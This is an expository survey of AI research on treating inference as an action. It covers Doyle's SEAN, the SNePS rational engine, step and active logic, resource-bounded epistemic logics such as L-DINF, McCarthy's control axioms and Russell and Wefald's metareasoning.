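In Doyle's example, a robot called Robbie is opening a door when a woman approaches, and he considers holding it for her. One policy, that a gentleman holds the door for a lady, gives him a reason to do so. A second policy, that modern women find chivalry insulting, defeats this reason but gives him none against holding the door, so he has no reason either way. He then thinks of general politeness towards his peers, which gives him a new reason that nothing defeats, and he holds the door. If Robbie had travelled back to the early twentieth century, he could have defeated the second policy and acted out of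 chivalry.

SEAN deliberates without using numbers. Doyle thought that different kinds of reasons, such as moral and economic ones, often have no common scale, so he wanted the program to settle each conflict according to its circumstances. SEAN uses the same method when it finds that some of its own beliefs conflict. It traces the reasons for those beliefs back to the underlying assumptions and deliberates about which assumptions to give up.

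SEAN also deliberates about when to stop deliberating. After applying a policy, it can apply another, settle on the best option so far, postpone the decision or drop it. If it stopped as soon as one option had a reason for it and none against it, it might have considered only that option. It therefore prefers an option that has survived an objection. Doyle cites Alfred P. Sloan of General Motors, who insisted that his executives argue about a plan before adopting it, even if they all agreed. A fixed order of preference, in which continuing comes first and dropping the decision comes last, ends this second round of deliberation, so a built-in rule again stops the regress.

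SEAN can draw some conclusions about its past from its records. If it finds no record of moving a certain block, it can conclude that it did not move it, provided that only an explicit intention could have led to the move. If a primitive might have moved the block to get at another one, SEAN can conclude only that it may have moved the block without recording it. The records of inferences also lack times, and the same set of reasons can be compatible with several sets of beliefs, so SEAN may be unable to reconstruct what it believed when it made an earlier mistake.

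Doyle had no complete, tested version of the program when he submitted the thesis. He had tried several versions of the interpreter on small problems and had done a first test of the deliberation methods as part of the interpreter. He had not fully implemented the component that maintains reasons, which was a revision of a system already used in many programs. He had not encoded much knowledge about any domain except the program itself, so the story about Robbie illustrates the method and is not the output of a run.

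He guessed that keeping all these records might multiply the memory a program needs by about a hundred. He thought that not keeping them would be worse, because they would let the program avoid searches that grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Whether he was right depends on how many searches the records prevent, which he could not measure. Some of his programs spent a quarter of an hour of processor time on trivial problems before they ran out of memory. He estimated that testing SEAN would take machines a thousand times larger. Computers passed that size long ago, but the test would also require a finished program.

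### One engine for reasoning and acting

Stuart Shapiro and his student Deepak Kumar, at the State University of New York at Buffalo, made more progress with a simpler design. They worked with SNePS, a system that stores knowledge as a network. Each node stands for something the agent can think about, such as a block, a proposition, an act or a plan.

In the research proposal *Toward an Amalgamated Model of Inference and Action*, Shapiro (1991) objected that planning programs usually represented facts, actions and plans in three different ways and reasoned about each separately. An agent built this way can perform an action but cannot have beliefs about it or discuss it.

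Kumar and Shapiro (1994), in *Acting in Service of Inference (and vice versa)*, proposed merging these parts. They argued that an inference rule specifies the act of believing something one did not believe before. A program that applies such rules is already a kind of actor, so it does not need a second module to execute plans. They cited McCarthy's 1986 abstract for the idea that inference is a mental action, although they did not use his situations. They called their single module for inferring and acting a rational engine.

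*The SNePS BDI architecture* (Kumar, 1996) describes the engine in detail. (BDI stands for beliefs, desires and intentions.) The agent has physical acts, such as picking up a block, and control acts, which arrange other acts into sequences, loops and choices. It also has two mental acts. `BELIEVE` adds a proposition to the agent's beliefs, and `DISBELIEVE` removes one, in which case the system also removes every belief that depends on it.

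Rules called transformers connect beliefs and acts in four ways:

| From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Belief | If something is a block, it is a support |
| Belief | Act | When something is broken, fix it |
| Act | Belief | After one picks up a block, the block is not clear |
| Act | Act | To pile A on B, put B on the table and then put A on B |

The engine can use many of these rules in both directions. It can start from a new belief and derive what follows, or start from a question or an intended act and search for what that requires. The same mechanism therefore draws conclusions, checks preconditions, reacts to events and breaks complex acts into simpler ones.

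Messages between the nodes trigger this. One kind of message is a query about whether the agent believes a proposition, another reports that it does, and a third signals to an act's node that the agent intends to perform the act. If a user asks the agent to pick up block A, the node for that act receives the third kind of message. It then sends queries to find the act's preconditions, check that they hold (A must be clear), and find the act's effects. Once the agent has established that the act is primitive, it performs the act. The engine then has the agent perform `BELIEVE` on the two effects, that it is holding A and that A is not clear, without checking whether it really has the block. Kumar called this theory of acting very simplistic and suggested that a later version could confirm the effects by sensing.

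Treating believing as an act does not let the agent plan every inference. If the agent infers that A is a support, the system labels this belief as derived and records the two beliefs it came from. If the agent instead performs `BELIEVE` on the proposition that it is holding A, the system labels the result as a hypothesis, which does not depend on other beliefs. An agent can therefore intend to believe something, but the belief it acquires is an assumption rather than a conclusion. The engine makes the inferences itself, and they do not appear as steps in the agent's plans.

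Kumar and Shapiro considered rewriting all the inference mechanisms as explicit plans, which they thought was theoretically possible. They decided against it because artificial intelligence had long treated inference as a basic operation, and because they wanted to keep an optimized implementation that does not repeat deductions that are still valid. Their agent can reason about rules, acts and plans, since these are all nodes in the network. But the messages that make up an inference are part of the engine, so the agent has no beliefs about them that it could use to start, compare or stop its inferences.

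### Looking at a block to find out what it is made of

The design's main achievement is that a question can lead the agent to act. Kumar and Shapiro describe an agent that believes that A is a block and that red blocks are wooden. A user asks whether A is wooden. Working backward from the question, the agent finds that it needs to know whether A is a block and whether A is red. It doesn't know whether A is red, so it replies that it does not know whether A is wooden.

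The user then tells it that looking is a primitive action, and that if one wants to know the colour of something, one should look at it. In the network, the second belief becomes a rule that applies to any object *x*:

`DoWhen(LOOKAT(x), Color(x,?y))`

The expression `?y` leaves the colour open, as the pattern in Haas's `prove` instruction left open the telephone number. When the user repeats the question, the agent proceeds as follows:

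| Step | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Works backward from "A is wooden" to "A is red" |
| 2 | Finds no belief about A's colour, but finds the rule about looking |
| 3 | Forms the intention to look at A and checks whether looking has any preconditions |
| 4 | Looks at A, which adds the belief that A is red |
| 5 | Infers that A is wooden, because A is a red block and red blocks are wooden |

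In most planning systems, the agent uses inference to prepare for action, for example by establishing that a block is clear before picking it up. Here the agent acts partway through an inference to obtain a missing belief, then continues the inference. A separate reasoner would normally have stopped at the second step because it cannot call the plan executor to make an observation.

The rule `DoWhen` ties the act of looking directly to the wish to know, as the Advice Taker's rule about observing did in 1958. The agent looks without first proving that looking will tell it the colour. An agent with the Scherl–Levesque axiom can prove this about its sensing actions, so it can compare different plans for finding something out. `DoWhen` also doesn't account for the time or resources that looking takes. The agent sends an unanswered question through ordinary inference rules and `DoWhen` rules alike,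 so it may look at a block whose colour it could have inferred. This hardly matters if it only has to glance at a table, but Kumar also imagined acts that query other agents or databases, which could be slow or expensive.

The agent also cannot work out a new plan. If it doesn't know how to break a complex act into simpler ones, it is supposed to plan from scratch, but Kumar marks this step "not implemented". The agent can therefore look at a block when a rule calls for it, but it cannot devise a longer series of actions and inferences to answer a question.

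Kumar reports trying the system in a simulated world of blocks and in a prototype interface to ARC/INFO, a geographical information system. Through the interface, the agent takes requests in English and operates ARC/INFO for the user. Shapiro had also planned to use Tileworld, a simulated environment for testing agents in changing surroundings, but Kumar's account five years later does not mention it. The account gives no measurements, such as speed or memory use, and does not compare the system with an agent that has a separate reasoner and plan executor. The traces show that a single engine can combine inference and action, but not that it does so better than two modules would.

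Kumar and Shapiro were also developing a general version, the OK BDI architecture, which would not depend on SNePS. *An AI Architecture Based on Message Passing* (Kumar 1993) outlines a design of this type. All propositions and acts respond to the same three messages, and particular kinds of propositions and acts can inherit or modify the standard responses. In principle, the agent could pursue many inferences and acts at once. The implementation ran on a simulated multiprocessor that handled one message at a time, so it could not test whether working in parallel would make the agent faster.

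### A cycle that decides when to think

Robert Kowalski, one of the founders of logic programming, made thinking a fixed step in the agent's routine. He and Fariba Sadri describe this routine, the observe-think-act cycle, in *From Logic Programming towards Multi-Agent Systems* (1999). The agent records its observations, reasons for a limited time, performs an action if it has found one, and repeats the cycle.

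Kowalski's book *Computational Logic and Human Thinking* (2011) uses an emergency notice from the London Underground as an example. A passenger sees a fire and, reasoning forward, concludes that there is an emergency and that someone has to get help. Reasoning backward from this goal, the passenger concludes that one can get help by alerting the driver, and can alert the driver by pressing the alarm button. The passenger then presses the button.

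Only pressing the button counts as an action. The agent makes inferences because it has reached the thinking phase, and a proof procedure determines which ones. The agent therefore never has to foresee what an inference will achieve, which avoids one of the difficulties of planning to infer. The time limit ensures that it keeps looking at the world even if it hasn't finished thinking. However, the agent cannot plan to think first about one problem and then, depending on the result, about another.

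The KGP (knowledge, goals and plan) model makes the order of the phases flexible. Antonis Kakas, Paolo Mancarella, Sadri, Kostas Stathis and Francesca Toni presented it in *The KGP Model of Agency* (2004). The agent's activity consists of transitions, such as revising its goals, extending its plan, making an observation or executing an action. A set of rules called a cycle theory determines the next transition, and some of these rules express preferences among the others.

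Suppose a KGP agent plans to buy a train ticket online, but does not know whether its internet connection is working. One cycle theory might give priority to checking an action's preconditions, so the agent tests the connection before trying to buy the ticket. Another might give priority to acting at once, so the agent tries to buy the ticket and learns from the result whether the connection works. A designer can therefore make an agent cautious or hasty by changing its cycle theory, while keeping its knowledge and goals the same.

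The cycle theory is made up of sentences, so the KGP model partly fulfils McCarthy's hope that a program's heuristics would be declarative. But these sentences control the agent from outside its plan. A plan can contain physical actions, messages to other agents and observations, but it can't contain the transition "extend the plan". The cycle theory also selects whole phases of reasoning, not individual inferences. Once it has selected planning, the planning procedure determines which rules to apply.

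### Starting and stopping activities

The Architecture for Intentional Agents includes actions labelled mental, with axioms for their effects. Justin Blount, Michael Gelfond and Marcello Balduccini describe the theory behind it in *A Theory of Intentions for Intelligent Agents* (2015). The agent can start or stop an activity, which is a goal together with a plan for reaching it. Someone such as its controller can select a goal for the agent or make it abandon one.

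In their example, Bob's boss selects his goal by telling him to meet his colleague John. Four rooms lie in a row, with Bob in the first and John in the third. Bob plans to move to the second room and then to the third, and starts this activity. On the way he sees John move to the fourth room. Bob infers that his plan will no longer lead to a meeting, so he stops the activity and starts another with a longer plan. If John had instead come to the second room while Bob was there, Bob would have stopped because he had already reached his goal.

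The axioms for these actions resemble those for moving between rooms. Selecting a goal makes it active. Starting an activity changes its status from inactive to in progress, and the status then records how many steps of the plan Bob has completed. The theory supplies roughly the kind of axioms that McCarthy considered still missing in 2004.

But none of these actions is an inference. Bob has to infer that John's move has spoiled his plan and work out a new one. He does both by running a solver, a program that computes which conclusions and actions are compatible with his axioms and observations. The solver runs in a fixed loop in which Bob interprets his observations, determines what he intends to do, attempts it and observes again. The axioms can therefore describe what will happen to Bob's intentions when he stops an activity, but not what he will come to believe by running the solver.

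## Logics in which inference takes time and effort

While Bob's solver is working out how to reach John in the fourth room, John may walk back to the third. The plan would then be wrong by the time the solver finishes, although it was correct when the solver started. Wooldridge, in *Intelligent Agents*, raises this as an objection to logical agents in general. Suppose that whenever an agent can prove `Do(a)` from its database, *a* is the best action in the circumstances the database describes. If the agent starts reasoning at time *t1* and finds the proof at *t2*, it has proved which action was best at *t1*, but by *t2* the world may have changed and another action may be much better.

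Wooldridge uses the term "calculative rationality" for choosing the action that was best when deliberation began. This is good enough for a chess player without a clock, because the board stays the same while the player thinks, but not for someone crossing a road. If the agent reasons in full first-order logic, its search for a proof may never end, so there is no guarantee that the gap between the start of deliberation (*t1*) and its end (*t2*) will be short.

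The axioms in the earlier examples cannot express the problem. In them, a situation changes only when someone performs an action such as moving a box, so nothing changes while the agent thinks. To describe reasoning that takes time, a logic has to distinguish the conclusions an agent has drawn from those it could draw, and describe how the agent draws new ones.

### Explicit belief and awareness

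Levesque addressed the first half of this in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984). Implicit belief still includes everything that follows, but he defined explicit belief using situations that, unlike possible worlds, can leave a sentence neither true nor false, or make it both. The agent explicitly believes the sentences that are true in all the situations it allows.

Suppose the agent explicitly believes `red` and `red → acid`, where the second means that the paper is not red or the solution is acid. The agent may allow an incoherent situation in which the paper is both red and not red. Both beliefs are true in that situation, whether or not the solution is acid. The agent therefore believes only implicitly that the solution is acid.

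Some inferences still take no effort. An agent that explicitly believes "*p* or *q*" also explicitly believes "*q* or *p*", which avoids one of the distinctions that Levesque disliked in the syntactic theory. In the important case where two sentences are both lists of clauses, a program can check whether explicitly believing one means explicitly believing the other in time at most proportional to the product of their lengths.

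In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1988), Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern pointed out that, under Levesque's definitions, the agent with the litmus paper must explicitly believe that either the solution is acid or the paper is both red and not red. The agent fails to conclude that the solution is acid only because it has not ruled out the contradiction. People usually miss a conclusion simply because they have not thought of it.

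Fagin and Halpern therefore gave the agent a set of sentences that it is aware of. *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief* sums up the approach as "implicit belief plus awareness". A chess player who is not aware of the sentence "this move wins" does not explicitly believe it, even though it follows from the rules and the position. Since the set may contain any sentences, the approach can represent any oversight.

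Both logics describe an agent's beliefs at a single moment. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990), in *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, objected that agents in these logics still draw conclusions instantaneously, even if they draw fewer. They also found it unclear how a sentence comes to be missing from the awareness set. Costantini and Pitoni (2020) similarly objected that logics of awareness do not use the concept of inference. If the chess player studies the position for ten minutes and finds the winning move, one can describe the player before and after with two awareness sets, but the logic does not connect the ten minutes of study with the change.

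### A clock that moves with each inference

In *Step-Logics*, Jennifer Drapkin (later Elgot-Drapkin) and Donald Perlis instead proposed studying the steps of an agent's reasoning, rather than the collection of all conclusions it ever reaches. Many logics contain sentences about time, but according to *Two Problems with Reasoning and Acting in Time*, their rules of inference work as they would for any other subject. In step logic, the reasoning itself takes time, and the agent can take this into account as it reasons.

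The agent starts with no beliefs, and its clock advances by one at each step. The rules of the main version are these:

- At step *i*, the agent believes `Now(i)`.
- Whatever it observes at a step becomes a belief at that step.
- If it believes *p* and `p → q` at one step, it believes *q* at the next. A second rule does the same for general laws with several conditions.
- If *p* appears inside one of its beliefs at step *i* but is not itself a belief, then at the next step it believes `¬K(i,p)`, meaning that it did not know *p* at step *i*.
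- If it believes both *p* and `¬p` at step *i*, then at the next step it believes `Contra(i,p,¬p)`.
- It keeps its other beliefs from one step to the next, except `Now(i)` and any two sentences that it has just found to contradict each other.

McCarthy wanted a term `now` in the mental situation calculus but did not say how the program would update it. Here, the first rule gets the current time from a clock, and the last rule drops the old time.

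The agent can know its own ignorance only as it was a moment ago. It cannot list every sentence it does not know at step *i* among its beliefs at that step, because there are infinitely many. Adding even one belief, such as "I do not know *p*", would also change the set of beliefs that the agent was examining.

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis tested the rules on an example of Moore's, in which someone reasons, "If I had a brother, I would know it. I don't know of one, so I have none." They wrote the first premise as

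`∀x (Now(x) ∧ ¬K(x−1, brother) → ¬brother)`

In words: if it is now time *x*, and I did not know at the previous step that I have a brother, then I have none. In the hardest version, the agent also has information that implies it does have a brother, for instance that its parents have two sons. Starting the count at step 1 and leaving out some of the agent's beliefs about its own ignorance, the derivation runs like this:

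| Step | New beliefs | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `two-sons`, `two-sons → brother`, and the premise above | Given to the agent |
| 2 | `brother`, `¬K(1,brother)` | Modus ponens, and the rule about not knowing |
| 3 | `¬brother` | The premise, with `Now(2)` and `¬K(1,brother)` |
| 4 | `Contra(3,brother,¬brother)` | The rule about contradictions |
| 5 | `brother` | Modus ponens again |

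At step 2, the agent concludes that it has a brother and also notices that it did not know this at step 1. From the second belief it falsely concludes `¬brother` at step 3. At step 4 it notices the contradiction, so it carries neither sentence over to step 5. But it still believes that its parents have two sons, so it derives `brother` again. It does not derive `¬brother` again, because that would require believing `¬K(3,brother)`, and it already believed at step 3 that it had a brother.

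In ordinary logic, every sentence follows from the contradiction at step 3, so the agent's beliefs would be useless from then on. In step logic, the agent can draw only those conclusions from a contradiction that its rules produce in a few steps, and it may repair the contradiction in the meantime.

The repair depends on how the premise is written. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis considered the equivalent sentence

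`∀x (Now(x) → (¬K(x−1, brother) → ¬brother))`

From this and `Now(2)`, the agent derives `¬K(1,brother) → ¬brother`, which no longer mentions the current time. The agent keeps this sentence, and because it is still true that the agent did not know of a brother at step 1, it continues to derive `¬brother` at every later step. The method also fails if the agent's other beliefs imply both `brother` and `¬brother` without referring to what it knows, because the agent will derive both again after dropping them.

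Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis proved that the agent's beliefs stay consistent at every step if it observes only logical truths that do not mention the time. But an agent in the real world has to learn things that are not logical truths, and some of them will be wrong. For that case they only conjectured that there is a powerful and natural class of step logics in which an agent always recovers from a finite number of contradictory observations.

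*Step-Logic and the Three-Wise-Men Problem* (Elgot-Drapkin, 1991) applied step-logic to the puzzle about the white spots. Earlier formalizations had left out the time the wise men need to think. The third man can draw a conclusion from the others' silence only if he can judge that they have had long enough to work out the answer.

### Reaching Nell before the train

McDermott first described a problem in which Nell is tied to the railway tracks, and Dudley has to work out how to save her and then do it before a train arrives. The time he spends planning leaves him less time to act. In *How to (Plan to) Meet a Deadline Between Now and Then* (1997), Nirkhe, Kraus and colleagues solved a version of this problem in their extension of step logic, which they called active logic.

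Dudley is at home, 30 paces from the tracks, and the train will arrive at step 50. He plans backward from the goal. At each step he estimates how long the actions in his plan will take, including the time he needs to fill in their details, and adds this to the current time. If the sum exceeds 50, he sets the plan aside.

| Step | What the estimate covers | Steps still needed | Expected finish |
|---|---|---|---|
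| 2 | Pulling Nell off the tracks | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | Untying her as well | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | Running to the tracks, distance not yet included | 9 | 13 |
| 5 | The same, with all 30 paces | 38 | 43 |
| 6 | The same, with the run divided into single paces | 37 | 43 |
| 7 | The same, with the times of the paces fixed | 36 | 43 |

Dudley has saved Nell by step 42. He has taken his first pace by step 7, and from then on the estimate falls by one at each step.

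The first estimates are far too low because they leave out the actions that Dudley has not yet thought of. If the train were due at step 40, he would still consider his plan feasible at step 4 and would find out only at step 5 that he would be late. Nirkhe and colleagues accepted this. Dudley counts the time he has already spent, which he reads from the clock. He does not try to predict how long he will spend choosing between plans, because he would then have to predict how long the prediction would take, and so on.

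He can also plan for things he will learn only on arrival. From home he cannot see how Nell is tied. He can untie either of two knots he knows in 2 steps, but if the knot is unfamiliar he will have to cut the rope, which takes 8. He therefore plans to bring a knife, look at the knot when he gets there, and allow 8 steps. He considers fetching the knife before or after running to the tracks, notices that the second order would mean coming back home for it, and drops that plan.

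*Stop the World! I Want to Think!* makes the general argument behind this work, that planning should be treated as an action. In the example, planning takes time just as running does. But Dudley doesn't decide which inferences to make. At every step he applies all his rules to all his beliefs at once, and refining a 30-pace plan takes no longer than a single use of modus ponens. Nirkhe and colleagues called this much parallelism unrealistic.

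They therefore proposed two limits. Dudley's short-term memory holds only a fixed number of beliefs at any step, and he reasons only with those. Each rule also has a "drain factor", a number that represents how much work it takes, and the drain factors of the rules he applies in one step may not add up to more than his capacity. The limit on memory makes the number of beliefs grow roughly in proportion to time, when it could otherwise grow exponentially. Dudley then needs a way to select the beliefs and rules that matter. The program chose at random among the beliefs relevant to his current focus, and Nirkhe and colleagues did not claim that their selection methods were the best.

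### Inference as an operator

To compare two inferences, one has to be able to state what would happen after each of them. Logicians had long used an operator for this in reasoning about computer programs, where `[α]P` means that P holds after one runs program α. Ho Ngoc Duc applied the idea to thinking in *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient, Agents* (1997). He wrote `⟨F⟩P` for "after some course of thought, P holds", and replaced the principle that agents know all the consequences of their knowledge by

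`K p ∧ K(p → q) → ⟨F⟩ K q`

If the agent knows *p* and knows that *p* implies *q*, it can come to know *q* by thinking. This holds for both the litmus test and the safe whose combination is a prime factor of a huge number, because the formula doesn't limit how long the thinking can take.

Thomas Ågotnes and Natasha Alechina made the steps explicit in *The Dynamics of Syntactic Knowledge* (2007). In their models, an agent knows a finite set of sentences, and each step leads from one such set to another. They used one operator for knowing at least a given set of sentences and another for knowing at most that set. The second operator makes it possible to state that an agent knows its premises but has not yet drawn any conclusion from them.

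Johan van Benthem and Fernando Velázquez-Quesada combined such steps with observation in *The Dynamics of Awareness* (2010). They started from Fagin and Halpern's awareness sets and added actions that change them. When the agent looks at the litmus paper, it rules out the situations in which the solution is alkaline. When it then infers that the solution is acid, it rules out no further situations but adds the sentence `acid` to its awareness set. The argument from logical omniscience still applies to the agent's implicit knowledge, but no longer to its explicit knowledge.

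Van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada proved a completeness theorem. An axiom system is sound if everything provable in it is true in all the models, and complete if it can prove everything true in all of them. With such a system, one can derive the effects of an inference from axioms, as Green derived the effects of moving a box.

*A Logical Theory of Belief Dynamics for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Balbiani, Fernández-Duque and Lorini, 2016) presents a logic with similar actions of perceiving and inferring. Its agents have a small stock of explicit beliefs and a larger stock of background knowledge. *A dynamic epistemic logic for resource-bounded agents* (Solaki, 2019) presents a logic based on experiments about how well people reason. Its agents can learn, forget and apply rules of inference, and each use of a rule takes up some of their cognitive capacity. Rules that people find harder can therefore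 be made to take up more capacity. For example, most people find it harder to infer "not *p*" from "if *p* then *q*" and "not *q*" than to apply modus ponens. Solaki's axioms are also sound and complete.

### Affording two inferences but not three

L-DINF, short for "Logic of Inferable", extends Lorini and Balbiani's approach to groups of agents with budgets. Costantini, Formisano and Pitoni, in *Cognitive Aspects in Epistemic Logic L-DINF*, describe four actions that change an agent's explicit beliefs. The agent can join two beliefs with "and", draw a conclusion from its explicit beliefs alone, draw one with the help of its background knowledge, or remove a belief that conflicts with another. They write `↓(p,q)` for inferring *q* from *p* with background knowledge.

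The formula `[G:α]P` means that P holds after at least one agent in group G has performed the action α, and that everyone in G has common knowledge of this. For a single agent *a* with litmus paper, one can write

`[a:↓(red,acid)] B acid`

This reads, "After *a* has inferred from the redness of the paper that the solution is acid, *a* explicitly believes that the solution is acid."

Suppose *a* needs to choose a flask. Its background knowledge includes three facts: if the paper is red, the solution is acid; if the solution is acid, the metal flask is unsafe; and if the metal flask is unsafe, *a* should use the glass one. Each inference uses one unit of resources, and *a* has two units.

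| Inference | Budget afterwards | Explicit beliefs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2 | `red` |
| `↓(red,acid)` | 1 | `red`, `acid` |
| `↓(acid,unsafe)` | 0 | `red`, `acid`, `unsafe` |
| `↓(unsafe,glass)` | Cannot pay | No change |

The agent ends up believing that the metal flask is unsafe but not that it should use the glass one. On the possible-worlds account, it would have known to use the glass one as soon as it saw the paper. A colleague can help in the logic of Costantini, Formisano and Pitoni (2021), *An Epistemic Logic for Multi-agent Systems with Budget and Costs*, where a group can pool its budgets for an action that exceeds one member's budget.

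The example works only because of how the designer set it up. In L-DINF, background knowledge is logically omniscient, so *a* already knows in the background that it should use the glass flask if the paper is red. It could therefore get from `red` to `glass` in a single inference, `↓(red,glass)`. To prevent this, the designer has to exclude that inference from the actions *a* can execute, or assign it a cost of 3.

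Some conclusions require no inference in L-DINF, because it identifies an explicit belief with the set of situations in which the belief is true, counting only those that the agent's background knowledge allows. If *a* knows in the background that the paper is red if and only if the solution is acid, the two sentences are true in the same situations, so believing one is the same as believing the other. If an agent's background knowledge includes arithmetic and it explicitly believes that the combination is the larger prime factor of 8051, it also explicitly believes that the combination is 97, without the effort that L-DINF requires for some easier inferences.

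Costantini and colleagues proved that their axioms are strongly complete, which means that whatever follows from a set of premises, even an infinite one, can be proved from it. They left costs and budgets out of the language partly to keep the logic's complexity reasonable. Halpern and Yoram Moses showed in 1992 that, even without costs, the standard logic of knowledge is PSPACE-complete when several agents may know things about each other's knowledge. This probably means that no method of reasoning in it is fast in all cases. The version of L-DINF described here does not allow beliefs about beliefs.

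Haas's robot predicted John's beliefs by assuming that John's theorem prover would be as successful as its own. But according to *Belief ascription under bounded resources*, agents with limited memory and computing power cannot be sure of getting each other's beliefs right, however long they reason.

Some of the latest work limits the resources available for observation or action rather than for inference. Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge on a Budget*, attach to each piece of evidence the budgets that would be enough to observe it. Their logics can distinguish what an agent could observe in principle from what it can observe within its budget, and they too have sound and strongly complete axioms. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a logic of strategies in which each action uses a fixed amount of resources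 and the total must stay within what the agent has. Neither limit would give the agent with the flasks a reason to think less, since it has already seen the paper and has not yet acted.

### Can the agent use the logic?

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis distinguished the theory an agent reasons with from a theory about the agent, which someone else can use to work out what the agent will believe at each step. Costantini and colleagues wrote L-DINF mainly for the second use, so that a designer could specify a group of agents and verify what the group will do. For example, the designer of the agent with the flasks could discover in advance that a budget of 2 is too small, and raise it.

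The logic would be less useful to the agent itself. In L-DINF's models, agents always know their budgets and the cost of each inference, but the language has no sentence for "I have 1 left" or "this inference costs 3", so an agent could not use such facts as premises. The logic in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic of Resource Bounded Information Mining Agents* (2024) can express facts of this kind, such as that an agent knows her budget is at least a certain amount, or that one piece of information costs less than another. But its agents spend their budgets on buying information, not on drawing conclusions.

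Even with such sentences, the puzzle about foreseeing one's own conclusions would remain. In the models, an agent knows automatically what its background knowledge implies, but a real program has to search for a proof. The effort the designer assigns to an inference may be unrelated to how long the search takes.

In active logic, the agent does use the logic. `Now(i)` and `¬K(i,p)` are sentences in Dudley's own language, and he uses the current time to decide whether a plan is still worth pursuing. He cannot use these sentences to choose one inference over another, because his rules apply automatically.

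Nowaczyk (2008), in *Conditional Partial Plans for Rational Situated Agents Capable of Deductive Reasoning*, combined active logic with ideas from the situation calculus. His agent is designed for environments where it can rarely find a complete plan, so it makes several short ones that branch depending on what it observes. It must then decide whether to carry one out or keep thinking, which requires some estimate of its own reasoning time and of how good each plan is. Since it usually cannot prove that a partial plan brings it closer to its goal, it learns from earlier attempts which plans tend to turn out well. Nowaczyk's main example is the Wumpus game, in which the agent explores a cave where a wrong move can kill it.

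## Deciding which inferences to make

When Nowaczyk's agent in the cave considers whether to go on thinking, it is already thinking. If it also has to decide whether to consider this, it needs an earlier decision, and a still earlier one before that. This regress follows from three assumptions:

- Every inference is an action that the agent chooses to perform.
- The agent makes each choice before it performs the action.
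- The agent makes each choice by inference.

Suppose the agent with the litmus paper is about to infer that the solution is acid. On these assumptions, it must already have chosen to make this inference, and it must have used another inference to make that choice. It must have chosen that other inference too, using a still earlier one, and so on. The chain has no beginning, so an agent that satisfied all three assumptions would never infer anything.

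Any agent that manages to reason therefore violates at least one of them. In active logic, Dudley's rules apply at every step whether or not he wants them to. Doyle's SEAN chooses some of its inferences, but it does so with a procedure that does not deliberate. Both designs stop the regress by letting some inferences happen without a prior choice, but they leave open which inferences should happen this way and how the agent should choose the others.

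### Few airports near Monterey

McCarthy wanted the agent to use sentences about how to search when choosing which inferences to make. In the November 1985 entries of *Mental Situation Calculus*, he worked on a problem he credited to Jeff Finger. A person in Monterey, California, wants to be in Denver within four hours, driving to an airport at 70 miles per hour and flying from there at 600. The problem is to find which airports make this possible.

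One can deduce from the speeds and the distance that the airport must lie within 185 miles of Monterey, so a program can ignore nearly all the world's airports. The 185-mile limit fits a distance of about 1,000 miles between the two cities. Driving to an airport 185 miles along the way takes 2.64 hours, and flying the remaining 815 miles takes 1.36 hours, for a total of four hours.

McCarthy briefly wondered whether a program with only an alphabetical list of airports should start with the flights to Denver instead. He decided that it should not, because far more cities are within a four-hour flight of Denver than there are airports within a three-hour drive of Monterey. The agent has to be able to state this fact and use it before it has enumerated either set. McCarthy began to write a general axiom for such cases. It concerns an agent that is looking for something with three properties,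 *p*, *q* and *r*, and that has a way to list the things with property *p* and check them for the other two. The main condition is

`estimated-number(p∧q) << estimated-number(p∧r)`

where << means "is much smaller than". If the condition holds, the agent should check for *q* before it checks for *r*.

In the example, *p* could be "is an airport", *q* "is within driving distance of Monterey" and *r* "is within flying distance of Denver". The agent expects far fewer airports to pass the driving test than the flying test, so it should apply the driving test first. McCarthy left the list of conditions unfinished and wrote the conclusion in plain English. The axiom also applies only after the agent has split its original goal, a limit on total travel time, into separate conditions on the drive and the flight.

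The axiom saves less work than the 185-mile limit could. An agent that goes through an alphabetical list still has to check how far every airport in the world is from Monterey, though it avoids checking how far most of them are from Denver. To avoid the long list, it needs another way to find candidate airports, such as looking at a map of the area around Monterey.

For the agent to use such an axiom, some part of the program has to look for sentences about control and follow them. McCarthy remarked that a theorem prover that works backward from its goal "may never use certain facts". The number of airports near Denver is such a fact, since no proof that the San Jose airport is close enough uses it as a premise.

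Lewis Carroll had illustrated the general problem in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. It asks Achilles to add a premise saying that if the others are true, so is the conclusion. It accepts this too, then asks for another premise that connects the longer list to the conclusion, and so on forever. However many premises are added, someone still has to draw the conclusion. Likewise, McCarthy's axiom has no effect until a program applies it, and the program can't wait for another sentence telling it to do so. Declarative control therefore needs some inferences that the agent doesn't choose to make, like those of the Advice Taker's deduction routine.

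In *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy wrote that programs built around a general theorem prover commonly produce many useless conclusions before they find a solution, because methods for controlling reasoning were poorly developed. Prolog reduces the problem by accepting only sentences of a restricted form, so the programmer can anticipate the course of the deduction and, in effect, choose many of the inferences in advance. McCarthy hoped that programs would need fewer such restrictions once their heuristics were also written as sentences.

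### What a calculation is worth

McCarthy's axiom determines the order of two tests, but it gives the agent no reason to stop looking for a better airport. To decide when to stop, the agent has to weigh what more thinking might gain against the time and computation it would use. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), J. E. Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed this in 1968. In *Principles of metareasoning* and their book *Do the Right Thing*, both from 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a theory of metareasoning, which is reasoning about which reasoning to do and when to stop.

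In their theory, a computation is worth the improvement it can be expected to make to the agent's choice, minus the cost of the delay. Suppose an agent estimates that its best option, A, is worth 10. It could think more about another option, B. There is a 0.2 chance that this will raise its estimate of B to 14, and otherwise the estimate will stay below 10. The expected improvement is

`0.2 × (14 − 10) = 0.8`

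If the delay lowers utility by 0.5, thinking gives a net gain of 0.3 on average, so the agent should think. If the delay lowers utility by 1, thinking gives a net loss of 0.2 on average, so the agent should choose A at once.

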